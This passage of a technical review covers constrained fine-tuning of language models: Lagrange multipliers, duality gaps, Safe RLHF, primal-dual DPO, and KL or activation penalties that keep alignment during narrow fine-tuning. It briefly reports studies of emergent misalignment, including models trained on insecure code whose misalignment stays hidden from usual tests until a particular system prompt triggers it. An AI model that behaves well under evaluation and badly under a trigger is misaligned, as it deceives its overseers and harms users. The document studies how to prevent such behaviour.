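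In a continuous example, Ramirez and colleagues minimise $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the solution is $x = 0.93$, where $\cos x$ is 0.6. Any penalty weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any penalty weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\cos x$ is 1.

The basic primal-dual method also fails on this example, because for every fixed multiplier the best $x$ is still at one end or the other. It needs damping, and the damping strength is another number to choose. Ramirez and colleagues used a controller that sets the multiplier from both the current violation and the accumulated past violations, and it found the solution at all eight limits they tried.

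These objections don't apply to every penalty. One can penalise only the excess over the limit:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + w \max\bigl(0,\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

When only violations are penalised, any weight above 2 gives exactly $\theta = 1$ in the one-number example, because staying further below the limit doesn't reduce the penalty. In the example with three models, any weight above 1.6 selects the intermediate one. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. The weight still has to be large enough, but the problem again includes the tolerance.

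### The duality gap

The algorithm above can be thought of as working on a slightly different problem from the original one. Instead of choosing the model first and letting an opponent choose the multiplier, the dual problem finds the lowest Lagrangian for each multiplier and then picks the multiplier for which that value is highest:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda).$$

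The dual optimum is never above the lowest task loss the constraint permits. The difference is called the duality gap, and strong duality means this gap is zero. If the problem is convex and some model meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), strong duality is guaranteed.

In the example with three models, the dual value peaks at 1.4 when $\lambda = 1.2$, where the original and the fully fine-tuned model tie. The lowest task loss that the constraint permits is 1.6, so the duality gap is 0.2. With a multiplier near 1.2, training would alternate between these two models and never settle on the intermediate one.

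Suppose the developer keeps both extreme models and tosses a coin for each prompt to choose which one answers. The average worsening is 0.5, which meets the tolerance, and the average task loss is 1.4, so this closes the duality gap. A single network could do at least as well if it could blend the two models' answer probabilities. If it could represent every assignment of probabilities to answers, it could represent every such blend, and the problem would be convex. The duality gap of a real network therefore depends on how well it can represent these blends.

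Paternain and colleagues' *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap when optimising over all possible policies (rules that assign probabilities to actions). When a network has to represent the policy, the gap is proportional to the approximation error. Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro's *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) proved a similar result for learning from examples. Its bound on the gap is proportional to the approximation error $\nu$ and to one plus the total size of the multipliers, so demanding constraints, which have larger multipliers, allow a larger gap.

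That result covered convex losses. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extended it to non-convex losses and included the error from having a finite number of examples in the analysis. The guarantee covers only new data from the same distributions as the training samples, so it doesn't apply to the two running examples.

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, brought the theorem to language models. They trained models to turn questions into database queries, rewarding correct results and requiring at least 95% of answers to satisfy each of five conditions, such as having the right format or containing a query that runs. Because they maximise a reward, the dual value $D^\star$ is above the best permitted value $P^\star$. They prove that

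$$0 \le D^\star - P^\star \le \bigl(\beta + B + B\,\|\lambda_\nu^\star\|_1\bigr)\,\nu.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on a KL penalty that keeps the model near the reference, and $\|\lambda_\nu^\star\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The reward and the constraint measures never exceed $B$ in size.
- For any possible policy, some setting of the network's weights gives answer probabilities, and a KL divergence from the reference, within $\nu$ of that policy's.
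- Some setting of the weights satisfies every constraint with a margin larger than $B\nu$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, $B = 1$, multipliers that sum to 2 and $\nu = 0.01$, the gap would be at most 0.031, or about three percentage points of accuracy. But the theorem gives no way to measure $\nu$, and the second assumption is hard to satisfy because it covers every conceivable way of answering. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) repeats the general lesson that richer models have smaller gaps. If so, LoRA could have a larger gap than training all the weights, since it restricts the changes a model can make, but this is inferred from the theory and has not been measured.

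The experiments support the method but don't test the theorem. With 3 billion parameters, the model correctly answered 81.3% of the test questions on Spider, a standard benchmark, compared with 79.7% for the team's own run of SQL-R1, which uses hand-designed rewards. Results at 7 billion parameters were mixed. The model scored 61.9% on the harder BIRD benchmark, below the 63.1% reported in the original SQL-R1 paper. The two methods use different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the multipliers.

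A small gap also doesn't mean that training finds a good model. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that the models produced as the multiplier changes may fail to solve the constrained problem even if the dual value is nearly right.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to combine RLHF with a constraint, in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model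 $C$, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x, \hat y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, \hat y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's own answer and $d$ controls how strict the limit is. They alternate between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, using a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also take images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive, and divides the losses by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier doesn't also mean enormous training steps.

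Three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's evaluation prompts. Researchers also searched for new harmful prompts between rounds, so the drop can't be credited to the multiplier alone. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is more relevant here. The extreme weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusted multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. But Dai and colleagues tried nothing between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have narrowed the gap.

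Safe RLHF measures reward and cost on answers to the same prompts. The medical example would need different prompts for reward and cost, which the Lagrangian also allows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit.

### Primal-dual preference optimisation

Safe RLHF involves training three models, which takes a lot of memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an earlier attempt to add a constraint to DPO, still relied on separate reward and cost models.

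Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number to two. They first train a model $\pi_r$ with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. Their method then exploits a known formula for the best policy $\pi$ at a given multiplier:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

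Solving for $c$ gives the difference in cost between two answers in terms of their difference in reward and the policy's probabilities. The model $\pi_r$ supplies the difference in reward, so the second model can be trained directly on pairs in which people have marked one answer as more harmful. The algorithm then samples answers from this second model, collects human safety labels for them, estimates the average cost and updates the multiplier. It therefore needs helpfulness pairs, harmfulness pairs and, after each round, new safety labels.

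Du and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds both the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are at most of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus errors from limited data. The result applies to a model drawn at random from the $K$ rounds. The proof assumes Slater's condition and that the probability of each answer can be adjusted freely. They leave networks with shared weights to future work. The error terms also grow with the number of possible prompts and answers, which is enormous for a language model, so the theorem is more useful for showing where errors come from than for predicting their size.

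In practice, Du and colleagues mostly don't update the multiplier, because collecting human labels during training is expensive. The main version of their method fixes it at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Only a variant called PD-DPO-adaLag adjusts it, starting from the model trained with the multiplier fixed at 2 and using an existing cost model in place of human labels. After less than an hour of further training, the variant did considerably better than its starting point, but the extra cost model may account for some of the improvement.

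Other methods with constrained objectives also use a fixed multiplier. According to Du and colleagues, SACPO, a method by Wachi and colleagues, presumes that the developer already knows the right one. PeCAN, by Huang and colleagues, is one of a family of methods that compute a multiplier before training and then keep it fixed. Du and colleagues compared their method with the PeCAN model at 3.2, the setting that had performed best in the original tests. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the fixed penalty explicit by including "Fixed Penalty Constraint Optimization" in its subtitle. A fixed weight can still produce a good model, but then the constraint describes the motivation for the method more than what the training enforces. It helps to check whether a paper states a tolerance and reports whether the final model met it.

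### Making the last model a good one

A guarantee about an average or random model isn't much use to a developer who plans to release the last one. The last model can be poor because the weights and the multiplier react to each other. A high multiplier makes the model overcautious, so the multiplier falls and the model breaks the limit again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that in a simple two-player problem the basic updates spiral away from the solution, even though their average is correct.

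Their remedy is to update the policy and the multiplier each against a prediction of the other's next value. In the experiments they do this for the multiplier by replacing its current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which extends the gradient's latest change by one step. If the policy can assign any probabilities to answers, they prove a bound on how far the latest policy and multiplier are from the solution, and this bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof needs Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every answer some probability. For networks with shared weights, and under further assumptions, they prove only that the model gets close to the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

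Like Safe RLHF, the method needs preference comparisons for each aim to train a reward model and a cost model. Li, Ju and Shroff used the two models that Dai and colleagues had released and about 27,000 training prompts. Their version ended with higher reward and better safety scores than the basic updates. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the basic method unstable, so the result shows that prediction makes training more robust. A carefully tuned basic method might do as well.

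A constraint can also be enforced without a multiplier. In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten models' reasoning without letting accuracy fall more than a set tolerance below the reference model's. They found that a badly tuned multiplier led to oscillation or overly conservative updates, so their algorithm checks accuracy on each batch instead. If accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance, the next step trains for accuracy, and otherwise it trains for shorter reasoning.

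On grade-school maths problems where the reasoning became shorter, accuracy fell in 20% of cases, compared with 29% and 34% for two methods with hand-designed trade-offs between length and accuracy. For a narrow fine-tune, the same rule would mean training on the task data while the alignment loss is within the limit, and on the alignment data when it exceeds the limit.

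## How can a small set of alignment examples enter the training?

A developer with a few hundred examples of good behaviour can train on them directly, penalise changes in how the model responds to the prompts in those examples, or train the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Each approach adds a term to the task loss. The weight on that term is usually fixed, but it could instead be a multiplier that is adjusted during training.

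### Mixing and up-weighting

The simplest method is to shuffle the alignment examples into the task data and fine-tune on everything together. Suppose there are $m$ task examples and $n$ alignment examples, each a prompt $a_i$ with a good answer $b_i$. If every example counts equally, mixing amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{n}{m}\,L_{\text{good}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{good}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(b_i \mid a_i).$$

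With $n = 300$ alignment examples and $m = 6{,}000$ task examples, the alignment term has a weight of $n/m = 0.05$. Up-weighting replaces $n/m$ with a penalty weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would have roughly the same effect as repeating each alignment example 20 times, so the model may memorise them.

Both methods need a good answer to every prompt. The reference model doesn't appear in the loss, so neither method holds any of its behaviour fixed. They only train the model to write the given answers, so any protection on other prompts has to come from generalisation.

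In the medical example, Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing in the 300 or so alignment examples slightly reduced alignment on broad questions. Giving these examples a large enough weight improved alignment but weakened the narrow behaviour. The researchers suspect the alignment data was part of the problem. It came from a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers, and some of the preferred answers were better than the alternative but still not very good. The alignment data also had only 221 unique samples, and a more diverse safety dataset worked better.

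Kaczér and colleagues got much better results from mixing, which they call interleaving. They added about 270 examples to each of four harmful datasets of 5,400 examples. On average, this cut misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 2.2% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with little effect on the narrow behaviour. The added examples came from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset that covers a wide range of requests. Their diversity probably explains some of the gap between the two teams' results, although the teams also used different models and different thresholds for misalignment.

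The proportion of harmful data also matters. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) added 100 alignment examples to customers' datasets of 1,000 examples, some pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer. A small Gemma model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to 3.1% of other harmful requests when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, and to 37.5% when 25% was.

Mixing can also hide misalignment from the usual tests by making it depend on whether the prompt resembles the harmful data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when they added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message)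 to format answers as Python strings. With the same system prompt but only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate was still 22.3%.

### Selecting examples by the gap in loss

If developers can add only a few examples, they will want the ones that best oppose misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues look for answers that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely. They first train $K$ models to be misaligned on purpose. For a candidate $d$, which is a prompt with a good answer, let $\ell_{\text{al}}(d)$ be the aligned model's average loss per answer token, and $\ell_k(d)$ the loss of the $k$-th misaligned model. The score is

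$$s_d = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}(d) - \ell_{\text{al}}(d)}{\ell_{\text{al}}(d) + c}, \qquad \bar\ell_{\text{mis}}(d) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k(d).$$

The small positive constant $c$ prevents answers that are very easy to predict, often short ones, from dominating the ranking. For example, without the constant, an answer with a loss of 0.02 under the aligned model and 0.06 under the misaligned ones would score 2, while an answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 would score 0.5. With $c = 0.1$, the scores are 0.33 and 0.45, so the second answer ranks higher.

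Averaging the score over several misaligned models makes it depend less on the subject any one of them was trained on. None of these models was trained on the dataset under test. For instance, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples for the insecure-code dataset using models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on so many refusals made the model's answers to general questions incoherent more often. The team therefore dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words. They concede that a language model would probably identify refusals better than keywords do.

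The table gives the percentages of misaligned and incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over the four harmful datasets, when the added examples amounted to 5% of the task data.

| Added examples | Misaligned, 7B model | Incoherent, 7B model | Misaligned, 32B model | Incoherent, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 7.7 |
| Random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Highest scores | 2.3 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 10.5 |
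| Highest scores, refusals removed | 1.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Random prompts, model's own answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

Selecting examples by the score alone didn't reduce misalignment any more than random selection did, and on the larger model it did considerably worse. Score-based selection did better than random selection only after the team removed the refusals. On the larger model, this advantage was small when the added data amounted to 5% and clearer at 50%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

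Selection takes little computing time. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with three misaligned 7-billion-parameter models takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning runs for 100 customers take about 80. Obtaining the misaligned models is harder. A provider can train them on known harmful datasets, but the scores then reflect the kinds of misalignment that those datasets produce. For the divisor example, a developer would probably need models trained to be sycophantic.

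### A KL penalty on alignment prompts

Instead of teaching the model particular answers, the developer can penalise it for moving away from the reference model on the alignment prompts $A$. Azarbal and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

This requires only the prompts and a reference model that the developer trusts on them, since the penalty preserves that model's faults too.

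The difference from imitation is clearest at a single token. Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach with ammonia, and the reference model starts its answer with "No" 70% of the time, "Never" 20% and something else 10%. The written answer in the alignment data starts with "Never". The network gives each token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's score is the token's current probability, minus 1 if it is the token in the written answer. At the start of training, the slope is −0.8 for "Never" and +0.7 for "No". A training step therefore raises the score for "Never" and lowers the score for "No", even though the reference model's usual answer was fine.

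For a KL divergence with the reference model first, the slope is the new probability minus the reference probability. It starts at zero for every token, so the penalty has no effect until task training begins to change the answer. If the probability of "No" then falls from 0.7 to 0.5, its slope becomes −0.2, and the penalty pushes the probability back up. The penalty corrects every token in the vocabulary this way at every position in the answer, whereas the written answer identifies only one correct token per position.

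Yi and colleagues tested how much the extra information helps by combining each kind of alignment loss with a correction to the task gradient. With only ten alignment examples, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of harmful requests when trained with the KL loss and 31.5% when trained to imitate written refusals. With 100 alignment examples and a customer's dataset that was 20% harmful, the rates were 4.4% and 11.7%. The KL version used nearly twice as much GPU memory-time, mainly because the reference model also has to process the text. The alignment and test prompts came from versions of the same collection of harmful requests, so the test measures how efficiently a model retains its refusals. Retaining refusals is easier than preventing emergent misalignment.

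Yi and colleagues put the reference model first in the divergence, whereas Azarbal and colleagues put the new model first. Putting the new model first makes the divergence more sensitive to bad answers that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.001, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.3. The divergence is 1.46 with the new model first, but only 0.35 with the reference first. If the reference model instead splits its probability equally between two good openings and the new model gives one of them 0.99, the divergence is 0.64 with the new model first and 1.61 with the reference first.

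The choice of direction may matter less in practice than this suggests. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two directions in safety training, with a "teacher" in place of the reference model. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, putting the teacher first gave only a slightly higher safety score than averaging the two directions.

### Answers that the model writes itself

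A reader of Azarbal and colleagues' post asked why the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. If the reference model had written the good answers, the two methods should be nearly the same. The algebra supports this for a divergence with the reference model first:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = H\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

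The left side is the average loss on answers sampled from the reference model. The entropy $H$ measures how varied those answers are and doesn't depend on the new weights. Lowering the average loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Training on one sampled answer per prompt gives a noisier version of the same signal.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that their answers had not come from the model itself, so mixing taught the model the patterns of that dataset, while the KL penalty kept it consistent with the reference model. They had not tried mixing in the model's own answers. Kaczér and colleagues did, by having the original model answer a random sample of the WildGuardMix prompts. Those answers made the trained model more coherent but no better aligned than random examples from the dataset did (last row of the table). The origin of the answers therefore probably doesn't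 explain the whole difference between the KL penalty and mixing. The poor quality of some of Azarbal and colleagues' answers may explain part of it, since the KL penalty compares the two models and doesn't depend on the quality of written answers.

A developer may not want to keep all of the reference model's answers, because some of them could be harmful. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method that filters a model's own answers for safety before training on them. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that the filter accepts the reference model's answer to prompt $x$, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of its accepted answers. For any other distribution $r$ over acceptable answers,

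$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}) = -\log \alpha(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

The last term is zero only when $r$ equals $p^{+}$, so using the model's own filtered answers makes the smallest change that satisfies the filter. That change is 0.11 if the filter accepts 90% of answers and 2.30 if it accepts 10%. This result applies to the training answers, and imperfect fine-tuning can still move the model further. The minimum is guaranteed only for benign prompts. On harmful prompts, the method also steers the model towards refusing, which can change the proportions among accepted answers.

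*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a compromise for developers who already have a safety dataset. The model rewrites each example's reasoning and answer in its own style, and the developer keeps the original wherever the rewrite fails a quality check. This is meant to avoid the loss of reasoning ability that can follow training on text unlike the model's own.

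### Matching hidden activations

The developer can also compare the two models before they produce an answer. Each of a network's $N$ layers passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Writing $h_l(x)$ for the activations at layer $l$, Azarbal and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\bigl\|h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{\theta_0}(x)\bigr\|^2\right].$$

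Like the KL penalty, matching activations requires alignment prompts and a reference model, but not examples of good answers. It is stricter in one respect, because it penalises differences in activations even when the two models give identical probabilities. It can also be too lenient, because the squared distance treats all directions alike, while a small change in a sensitive direction may alter the answer a great deal. One reader of the post suggested matching only the directions that matter for the alignment examples.

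The method looked promising in the divisor example, though the results there varied widely between runs. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) uses almost the same loss for the reverse purpose, to keep a model's specialist abilities while restoring its safety. All the weight is on safety at first, and it shifts on a schedule until safety and keeping the abilities are weighted equally. Matching activations is thus a general way to preserve behaviour, and the choice of prompts determines which behaviour it preserves.

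### Preference optimisation on pairs

Direct preference optimisation needs a good answer $y^+$ and a bad answer $y^-$ to each alignment prompt. Azarbal and colleagues add its loss to the task loss:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

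The expression in the large brackets measures how much more probable the good answer is, relative to the bad one, under the new model than under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off as this margin grows. Since the loss depends only on a comparison, the good answer doesn't have to be excellent, so the method suits the preference dataset that worked poorly for mixing. In the medical example, this method and the KL penalty were the two most successful.

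But the loss constrains only the margin between the two answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probability of the good answer rises by 1 and that of the bad answer falls by 4, the preference loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47. It drops by the same amount if they fall by 3 and 8 respectively. In the second case, the model has become less likely to give either answer, and the loss doesn't determine what it will say instead.

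Hounie and colleagues saw a large change of this sort with Safe-DPO, a version of the method for safety training. In one setting, the trained model gave harmless answers 78.6% of the time but won only 15.7% of comparisons with the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Its KL divergence from the original was 2.69. Their own method, which constrains each example separately, produced 96.6% harmless answers and a 45.0% win rate, with a divergence of 0.15. These models were not also learning a narrow task, but the comparison shows how far preference training can move a model when nothing else restrains it.

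### The narrow solution may not last

A KL penalty can train a model to give bad medical advice while keeping it largely aligned elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues mention an independent experiment on the same medical data in which the penalty also did this better than mixing.

However, the result appears to be fragile. Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to suppress the spread, and they argue that the narrow solution is less stable and needs a larger change to the weights. Kaczér and colleagues report that a small amount of further training without the penalty brought the spread back.

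This is to be expected from a binding constraint if the later training uses similar data, because the task loss still favours the broad solution and only the penalty was keeping the model away from it. A developer who continues such training would therefore need to keep the alignment prompts and the reference model, and apply the penalty again.

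## How far does a constraint on some examples protect behaviour elsewhere?

A developer who limits changes on 300 alignment prompts hopes that the model will also behave well on other prompts. The training objective doesn't include those prompts, so protection on them depends on how the network generalises. Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about this situation, one on the damage to alignment and one on the loss of task performance. Azarbal and colleagues measured how far protection spreads in practice, and the theorems explain only part of what they found.

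### A bound on the damage to alignment

In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the developer wants to preserve a model's behaviour on its original alignment data. The prompts in that data follow a distribution $D_s$, and $\mu_s(x)$ is the distribution of good answers to prompt $x$. The original data may not be public, so the developer trains on proxy data, with prompts from $\hat D$ and answers from $\hat\mu$. The task data has prompts from $D_f$ and answers from $\mu_f$. The theorems cover the penalty version of the problem:

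$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\,y\sim\mu_f(x)}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D,\,y\sim\hat\mu(x)}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The damage $G_s$ is the model's loss on the original data minus the lowest loss that any model could have there. This equals an average KL divergence:

$$G_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mu_s(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

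The first theorem assumes realisability, which means that the network can represent each of the three answer distributions. It also assumes a bound, which Chen and colleagues state as $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \le C$ for some constant $C$. Every model meets this condition with $C = 0$, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Their proof needs the stronger condition $|\log p_\theta(y \mid x)| \le C$, which means that the model gives every answer a probability of at least $e^{-C}$.

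Chen and colleagues give the result without constants. With the constants from their proof, Theorem 1 is

$$G_s \le \frac{2C}{\lambda} + 2C\sum_x\bigl|\hat D(x)-D_s(x)\bigr| + 2C\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\sum_y\bigl|\hat\mu(y\mid x)-\mu_s(y\mid x)\bigr| + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s(x)\,\|\,\hat\mu(x))\bigr].$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ appears only in the first term. Raising it from 10 to 100 cuts that term from $0.2C$ to $0.02C$ and leaves the others unchanged. The second term depends on how much the proxy prompts differ from the original ones, and the last two depend on how much the answers differ. A heavier penalty therefore can't make up for unsuitable proxy data.

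The proof goes from the original data to the proxy data and back:

1. Compare the trained model's loss on the original data with its loss on the proxy data. No answer has a loss above $C$, so the two averages can differ only to the extent that the datasets do.
2. Compare the trained model's loss on the proxy data with the lowest possible loss there. By realisability, some setting of the weights gives the proxy answers to every prompt. The trained model has a penalised loss at least as low, so $\lambda$ times its excess loss on the proxy data can't exceed what it gains on the task. That gain is at most $2C$, which gives the term $2C/\lambda$.
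3. Compare the lowest possible loss on the proxy data with the lowest possible loss on the original data. This adds the mismatch between the datasets a second time, along with the KL term.

The bound is very loose. $C$ applies to a whole answer, so if the probability of a token can fall to one in a million, a 50-token answer needs a $C$ of about 691. No loss exceeds $C$, so the damage can't either, and the theorem is informative only if its right-hand side is below $C$. This requires a penalty weight above 2 and a sum over prompts below 0.5. The sum is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no prompt in common, so the proxy prompts must largely coincide with the original ones. The sum doesn't measure similarity in meaning, so questions about capital cities are as far from questions about rivers as they are from requests for computer code.

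### A bound on the cost to the task

The second theorem concerns $G_f$, the model's loss on the task data minus the lowest possible loss there. Theorem 2 limits it by the conflict on prompts that occur in both the task data and the proxy data:

$$G_f \le \lambda\sum_{x \text{ in both}}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\bigr).$$

The proof compares the trained model with a composite model that gives the task answers to task prompts and the proxy answers to all others. No model has a lower task loss than the composite. Because training minimises the penalised sum, any excess task loss in the trained model must be offset by a lower loss on the proxy data. The composite's loss is already as low as possible on proxy prompts outside the task data, so the trained model can only have a lower loss on shared prompts, where the composite gives the task answer. The KL divergence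 in the bound is the largest possible reduction in loss on those prompts.

Suppose the task data and the proxy data share only one prompt, a question about whether to see a doctor for chest pain. In the proxy data, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and in the task data these proportions are reversed. The KL divergence is then $0.9\log 9 + 0.1\log(1/9) = 1.76$. If this prompt makes up 10% of the proxy data and $\lambda$ is 2, the bound is $2 \times 0.1 \times 1.76 = 0.35$. If the developer removes the prompt from the proxy data, the datasets share no prompts and the bound is zero for every penalty weight. The bound would also be zero if the prompt stayed but both datasets had "yes" and "no" answers in the same proportions, because the KL divergence would be zero.

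In this example, if the shared prompt makes up 20% of the task data, the two datasets have equal and opposite effects on the answer, so the best model answers "yes" half the time. Its actual task loss is 0.07 above the minimum, about a fifth of the increase the bound allows.

The composite is the narrow solution the developer wants, such as bad advice on medicine and good answers on everything else. Theorem 2 holds only if a single setting of the weights can represent the composite. The assumption as stated doesn't quite guarantee this, because it covers each dataset's answers separately. A large network can probably represent the composite, but both theorems also assume that training finds the lowest penalised loss.

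Matching the composite on every task prompt and proxy prompt wouldn't protect behaviour on other prompts, because a model that did this but gave harmful advice elsewhere would have exactly the same penalised loss as the composite.

### The experiments on Llama-2-7B

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B, a long-outdated model from 2023. They first trained the base model on Orca, a dataset of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original alignment data. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets with LoRA, adding a penalty on proxy data.

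Two of the proxy datasets, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4, have the same prompts. Alpaca's answers come from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and Alpaca-GPT-4's come from GPT-4, as Orca's do. At every positive penalty weight, the damage was smaller with Alpaca-GPT-4 than with Alpaca, and smallest with Orca itself. Comparing the two Alpaca datasets is a good test of one part of Theorem 1, because only the answers differ.

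The evidence for Theorem 2 is weaker. With Orca as the proxy data, the model came closest to its best possible task loss on Commitpackft, a dataset of code changes, and did less well on Alpaca. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since Alpaca's prompts are general instructions like Orca's. But they judged overlap by subject and didn't count shared prompts, and code differs from general instructions in many other ways. They also used penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for this comparison, and the bound in Theorem 1 is above $C$ throughout that range. The experiments can therefore support the direction of the effects the theorems predict, but not the numerical bounds.

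The paper's "safety loss" is the loss on 20,000 Orca training examples, which include summaries and reasoning problems, so it is also not specific to safety. The results show that training a model on data similar to a dataset helps preserve its answers to that dataset. They do not show whether the model would also stay honest or refuse to help with a crime.

### Alignment examples close to the problem

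Azarbal and colleagues measured a misaligned behaviour, confirming users' false claims about divisors, and tested whether alignment data on different subjects prevented it. Corrections of false claims about divisors did, but corrections on more distant subjects did not. They say that closeness in meaning between the alignment data and the prompts to be protected helps predict success, but they describe the evidence for this as anecdotal. Results in the divisor experiments also varied considerably between training runs.

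The pattern also fits the medical example, where a more varied safety dataset protected the model better. Varied data is more likely to contain something close to any given test prompt. The answers in the two datasets may also have differed in quality, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

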